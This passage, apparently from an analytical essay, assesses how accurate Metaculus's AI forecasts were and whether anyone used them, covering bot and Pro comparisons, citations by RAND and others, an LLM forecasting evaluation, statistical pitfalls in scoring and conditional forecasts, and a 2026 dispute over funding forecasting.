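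A single success may mean little, as one question about AI shows. In early 2025, the Pros gave a 0.7% chance that a Metaculus bot would finish in the top 100 of that quarter's Cup, while the bots gave 81%. One did finish in the top 100, and if those were the two team forecasts, the bots gained 475 points on the question, enough to raise their average over 100 questions by almost five points. Yet the Pros had looked up the bots' current ranks, 277th and 299th, which the bots had failed to find. Metaculus attributed the bots' forecast partly to general optimism about AI progress.

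Forecasts of AI milestones often look years ahead, and accurate bots are too new to have been tested over such periods. Yann Riviere, a forecaster at the AI forecasting company Mantic, thinks human judgement still has an edge in such forecasts. Astral Codex Ten also expresses doubt that success on ordinary questions carries over to unusual, long-term ones.

Questions about AI policy are also often conditional, such as how much a new law would reduce a risk. In Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, from November 2026, forecasting researchers say that AI systems are still worse than top superforecasters at conditional questions. In tests by the Forecasting Research Institute about a year earlier, AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones, apparently because they didn't fully understand them.

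## Who used the forecasts

Open Philanthropy hoped that Metaculus's forecasts would lead to better decisions. Evidence that they did comes in three grades, from weakest to strongest: somebody cited a forecast, somebody used a forecast or the question behind it in an analysis, or somebody acted differently because of a forecast.

A forecast can change what people believe without changing what they do. Suppose a foundation will fund a project only if it thinks AGI before 2035 is at least 40% likely. A Metaculus forecast that raises the foundation's estimate from 50% to 70% doesn't change its decision, but one that raises the estimate from 35% to 45% leads it to fund the project.

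People have cited and analysed the AI forecasts, but evidence that one changed a decision is much harder to find.

### Citations

*Generative AI in Cybersecurity* (2024) includes the Metaculus median for the first general AI system, then 2032, in a table of views on when AGI might arrive. The table also covers the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, DeepMind's chief executive Demis Hassabis and a survey of 738 AI experts. The Metaculus row refers to the community's "history of strong performance" and its constantly changing forecasts. The citation doesn't show how much a reader should trust 2032 over the other views.

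Journalists and podcasters cite the forecasts too. In May 2026, Turan discussed the site's forecasts of AI's effect on jobs on the Scaling Laws podcast, in *Forecasting AI's Impact on the Economy with Deger Turan, CEO of Metaculus* (2026). The forecasts include a possible fall in total employment by 2035 and differ sharply from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics' projections. Someone planning a training course might choose differently depending on which they believed. But an interview with the company's own chief executive shows only that the forecasts attracted attention, not that anyone used them.

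Metaculus wrote some of its earliest AI questions for policymakers. From December 2018 to December 2019, it ran a tournament with Stanford University's AI Index, a project that collects data on AI. The organisers used structured interviews to find 100 questions that policymakers were likely to value. *Measurement in AI Policy* (2020) summarises the results Ben Goldhaber of Metaculus presented. Forecasters had made 2,700 predictions, and their Brier score so far was 0.146.

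That score is much better than the 0.207 on the binary AI questions Metaculus scored in 2023, but many of the 100 questions had not yet resolved, and the early ones may have been easier. Goldhaber's summary doesn't mention any policymaker who used the answers, so this case is also only a citation.

The International AI Safety Report, which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs, summarises the science for governments. More than 30 countries and international organisations nominate members of its advisory panel. Searches of the first full edition, *International AI Safety Report* (2025), and its successor, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), found no mention of Metaculus. A search by name could miss a forecast taken from somebody else's review.

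Josh Rosenberg, chief executive of the Forecasting Research Institute, says the Safety Report prominently cites his institute's work, as do the AI Index and some reports by the research organisation RAND. In his reply to *Forecasting is way overrated and we should stop funding it*, he argues that forecasts from platforms are hard to cite in government reports because they don't come from the kinds of experts policymakers usually rely on. His institute competes with Metaculus for grants and attention, but his explanation is plausible, because a civil servant can defend the median forecast of a panel of economists more easily than that of 1,900 website users, even if the users have the better record.

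The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention has used Metaculus forecasts of respiratory diseases, but that isn't evidence about AI.

### Use in analyses

RAND has made fuller use of the AGI dates. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) reviewed four families of methods: expert surveys, crowd forecasts and prediction markets, models based on computing power, and trend extrapolation. They report that the Metaculus median moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026, and they use this shift to support one of their main findings, that several methods now give earlier dates.

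They gave the Metaculus date no numerical weight and did not endorse any forecast, but they argued that agreement between independent methods strengthens the case for earlier dates. The methods aren't fully independent, though. The original page for the weak AGI question cited a survey of AI researchers, and everyone involved could see the same new models. If Metaculus users and surveyed researchers both moved their dates because of ChatGPT, their agreement adds little evidence beyond ChatGPT itself.

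Sarma and colleagues also say the Community Prediction is well calibrated, citing Metaculus's own track record page. That page covers all subjects, and the audits found that the site did much worse on AI. Some of the weaknesses they discuss, such as bettors having to tie up money for decades, apply to markets and not to Metaculus. But they warn that Metaculus's criteria for AGI are easier to meet than many definitions of it.

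Their advice to the US government would probably be the same without the Metaculus figure, since it hardly depends on whether the median forecast was 2033 or 2036. They want planners to treat AGI like a war over Taiwan and prepare for it without first agreeing on how likely it is. They also want planners to reassess when they see concrete signs, such as AI systems completing several-week software projects on their own.

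Other researchers use Metaculus's questions to test AI systems. In *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters*, Lu (2025) gave 12 language models 464 yes-or-no questions from the 2024 bot contests, on subjects such as politics, economics and sport. The events happened after the models' training data ended. For each question, a news service supplied summaries of up to 30 articles. Each model made five forecasts per question, and Lu scored both their median and their mean.

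OpenAI's o3 was the best model on the larger set. The table gives the scores for its median forecasts and those of the Pro Forecasters, who answered only some of the questions.

| Forecaster and period | Questions | Average Brier score | Median Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3, July to September 2024 | 334 | 0.135 | – |
| Pros, July to September 2024 | 157 | 0.157 | 0.0225 |
| o3, October to December 2024 | 130 | 0.138 | – |
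| Pros, October to December 2024 | 41 | 0.122 | 0.0196 |

Lu concluded that the Pros were far ahead of o3 by comparing the Pros' median Brier score, 0.0225, with o3's average, 0.135. Brier scores usually include many small errors and a few large ones, and a median ignores the size of the large ones. A forecaster who gives 85% to one outcome on every question and is right on four out of five has a median score of 0.0225 and an average of 0.1625.

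On average, o3 did slightly better than the Pros on the first set and slightly worse on the second. Both gaps could be due to chance, and the Pros answered fewer questions, so these scores don't show which was better. Metaculus's matched contests are better evidence. The Pros won those in 2024, but against models older than o3.

The claim that o3 "ostensibly" beat the human crowd is also weak. Lu took the crowd scores, 0.149 and 0.121, from two earlier studies that used different questions. The model did better than one crowd and worse than the other, and neither comparison shows how a crowd would have done on these 464 questions.

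The study deals well with leaks of later information, a common problem in such tests. Lu gathered the news for the first 334 questions afterwards and filtered it by date, so some later information could have been included. For the other 130, Lu collected the articles on the day each question opened. The model's scores were almost the same on both sets, which suggests that leaks didn't help it much. Asking o3 to write a fictional conversation between two famous forecasters, instead of asking it directly, worsened its score on the first set to 0.199.

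Lu's analysis used Metaculus's questions and their outcomes, but not its predictions about AI. The average question resolved 38 days after the forecast, so the results provide little evidence about predicting AGI. Lu credits a 2024 Metaculus presentation with inspiring the research, which shows that the company can influence what people study.

The audits, Hobbhahn's essay and Prieto's analysis of the AI tournament, which Open Philanthropy published, belong in the same grade. Prieto did not use the forecasts to decide which grants to make.

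### Decisions

The clearest account of a forecast affecting one of Open Philanthropy's own decisions concerns Rosenberg's institute rather than Metaculus. Rosenberg says in his reply that the institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament partly inspired Open Philanthropy's call for proposals on better AI benchmarks. The tournament's forecasters expected AI systems to reach top scores on most existing benchmarks within a few years. They also found that progress on those benchmarks had little bearing on why people disagreed about AI's impact.

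Rosenberg says the institute was told that this influenced the decision to launch the call, and the public announcement cites the tournament. The organisation reporting this changed decision also takes credit for it, but others can check the citation. The call appears to be the same one that gave Metaculus $532,400 for its bot contests. If so, another group's forecasts helped bring about one of Metaculus's grants. Nobody in the discussion seems to have given a similar example for Metaculus's AI forecasts.

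One person who writes Metaculus questions said in the same discussion that they wanted answers but usually didn't change their mind when the answers came, because the questions attracted so few forecasts. In *Why forecasting fails decision makers*, James Newport says that even organisations in effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources, struggle to use forecasts in their decisions and grantmaking. Newport directs the Swift Centre, which sells forecasting to organisations, so he could gain from pointing out this problem, but it would also be awkward for him to criticise likely clients without cause.

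The forecasts are more likely to influence career choices. Rosenberg says that AI timelines have had major effects on careers and that 80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation, takes them into account. When Sarma and colleagues discuss trends on prediction platforms, they cite a review of timelines that Todd wrote for 80,000 Hours. A student could therefore hear a Metaculus date from a careers adviser who had read it in a review. But the forecasts Rosenberg names as influential are the AI 2027 scenario, a prediction by Anthropic's chief executive and a survey of AI researchers, none of which came from Metaculus.

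Metaculus recognised the difficulty while rebuilding its site in 2024. Chevalier wrote that newcomers "do not know what to do with a 75% forecast" and that many questions might not change anyone's mind even if they had a definite answer. He proposed writing questions with decision-makers and showing more of the reasoning behind forecasts. He also wanted more conditional questions, tied to the choices a decision-maker could make.

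Conditional forecasts can mislead people about the effect of a choice. Suppose AI is equally likely to prove dangerous or fairly safe. A proposed law would cut the chance of a serious accident by a third either way, from 30% to 20% if AI is dangerous and from 3% to 2% if it is safe. Legislators are 80% likely to pass the law in the dangerous case and 20% likely in the safe one. Then the correct conditional forecasts are

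P(accident | law) = 0.8 × 20% + 0.2 × 2% = 16.4%

P(accident | no law) = 0.2 × 30% + 0.8 × 3% = 8.4%

Accidents are almost twice as likely if the law passes, even though the law itself makes them less likely. The forecasts are right, but a legislator who took them as a measure of the law's effect would vote the wrong way. Chevalier called this confounding and suggested, among other things, asking forecasters to estimate the effect itself. Those estimates would be more useful to a legislator, but nobody could score them, because nobody would see the outcomes both with and without the law.

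### The 2026 dispute over funding

Marcus Abramovitch, once the top-ranked trader on Manifold, argued on the Effective Altruism Forum in 2026 that forecasting is overrated and should lose its philanthropic funding. He estimated that effective altruists had spent nearly $100 million on it. Open Philanthropy's awards to Metaculus would be about an eighth of that. The total is rough, and Newport pointed out that it included millions of dollars that the Swift Centre had never received.

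Abramovitch wrote that forecasters have a tool they like and look for problems it might solve, when they should start with the problem. This criticism applies only partly to Metaculus's AI work. Open Philanthropy started with a problem when it commissioned the 2019 forecasts, because it wanted to know how AI would progress. The criticism applies better to the platform grants, which were made in the broad hope of improving decisions in many fields.

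He also argued that so much spending should have produced visible results by now. Donors can point to hens out of cages and lives saved from malaria, but he knew of little evidence that a forecast had led to a demonstrably better decision. Funders can reasonably make risky bets in the hope of a large payoff, but they should stop if it doesn't come. He added that funders had paid for platforms and tools when they could have bought forecasts on important questions. Metaculus's 2022 prizes, for example, were tiny compared with that year's grant.

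Finally, he thought forecasting feels useful because it is fun. Someone who moves a forecast on an AI question from 57% to 53% may feel they have improved the world's knowledge when they have mostly played a game. A commenter on *New Open Philanthropy grantmaking program forecasting*, the launch announcement, had already admitted to being "somewhat addicted" to Metaculus and spending more time on it than they thought wise. This enjoyment is a reason to discount users' enthusiasm, though a forecast made for fun can still be useful to a reader.

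Some of the replies conceded a lot about Metaculus. Newport would keep funding it as a public good, but with "hundreds of thousands" of dollars, and he expected Polymarket to meet most of the need eventually. Even $900,000 would be less than a quarter of the average platform grant. A forecaster at the Swift Centre liked Metaculus but thought it had received a lot of money and "not clearly changed much". Both work for an organisation that might gain if funders moved money from platforms to advice, but their criticism is consistent with how little evidence there is that the forecasts changed decisions.

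The public-good argument is that reading a forecast doesn't use it up, so a site can be worth funding even if no single reader would pay for it. Polymarket is a weaker substitute on AI than Newport suggests. Traders have little reason to tie up money for years on a question about AI in 2035, and Newport accepted that many informative markets would never attract enough trading to be reliable. But funders could keep Metaculus's AI questions open without funding the whole site, and the public-good argument doesn't show how much those questions are worth.

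Abramovitch told another commenter that asking three smart people would be more informative than a crowd. The economist Eva Vivalt, who works on a platform for forecasting the results of social science experiments, answered that the benefits of a crowd appear with as few as five or ten people. In her research, averaging forecasts cut the mean squared error by about 60%, and further adjustments cut the remaining error by about 60%.

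The statistics give some support to both. Suppose that forecasters are equally good, that each one's error has variance σ², and that any two errors have correlation ρ. The expected squared error of the average of n forecasts is

σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

Averaging can't remove the error variance that all forecasters share, σ²ρ, however large the crowd. A group of n people gets 1 − 1/n of the possible improvement, which is 67% for three people, 90% for ten and 97% for thirty. Three smart people therefore do fairly well, and the last 1,800 forecasters on an AGI question add very little. A platform's advantage has to come from finding better forecasters, weighting them well or keeping forecasts up to date, rather than from size alone. On neglected questions, Metaculus may not have even ten active forecasters.

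An employee of Founders Pledge, which has made several forecasting grants, thought the main benefit came from the process of forecasting. When investigating a grant to a security think tank, they found that almost everyone valued this process more than the numbers, because it made people write clear questions and show where they disagreed. They doubted that any important institution would act differently on a forecast of 65% than on one of 63%. *Twelve essays we liked on EA funding, SF fieldbuilding, and decision-relevant forecasting*, a post announcing an essay prize, includes a similar point from Newport, who sees the real value in two colleagues discovering that their forecasts are 40 points apart. If they are right, Metaculus is poorly placed to help, because people who read a public median don't see the argument that produced it.

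In the LessWrong discussion of Abramovitch's essay, Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project agreed with part of its argument. He was more excited about deep work such as AI 2027, which introduces new ways of thinking, than about collecting many people's quick forecasts. He still ran yearly surveys of AI forecasts to show whether progress was faster than people expected and to find out who predicts it well, though he did not expect the predictions to be directly useful for important decisions. By this standard, Metaculus's AI forecasts could be worth having even if no official reads them, provided somebody scores them and learns from the errors.

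The dispute was also about the burden of proof. Rosenberg argued that forecasting research, like the work of think tanks or the statistics website Our World in Data, has real benefits that are spread out and hard to measure. Vivalt suggested estimating the share of an organisation's budget that forecasts inform and how much they improve its choices. Abramovitch distrusted such calculations because people are bad at estimating small percentages.

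If Metaculus's forecasts informed $500 million of spending, they would repay Open Philanthropy's $11.9 million by making that spending 2.4% more effective. Nobody could detect an improvement that small, so the absence of visible results doesn't prove that the grants failed. But a supporter could defend almost any grant this way by assuming that the forecasts informed a large enough budget.

Another commenter insisted that organisations that take the money must supply the evidence, and that saying a forecast "informed" a policy isn't enough, because the effect could have been harmful. Rosenberg replied that his institute's best examples were confidential and that it shared them with its funders. The funders can therefore judge the work, but everyone else has to rely on the word of people who gave or received the money.

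Confidentiality is a weaker defence for Metaculus's public AI forecasts. A government department might keep quiet about a private study it commissioned, but it has less reason to hide that it read a website. But readers of a public forecast don't have to tell Metaculus they used it, and may not remember later which of several sources changed their minds. Metaculus could find out more by surveying the people who follow its AI questions about what they did differently, or by recording what a partner planned to do before seeing a forecast and comparing that with what the partner did afterwards.
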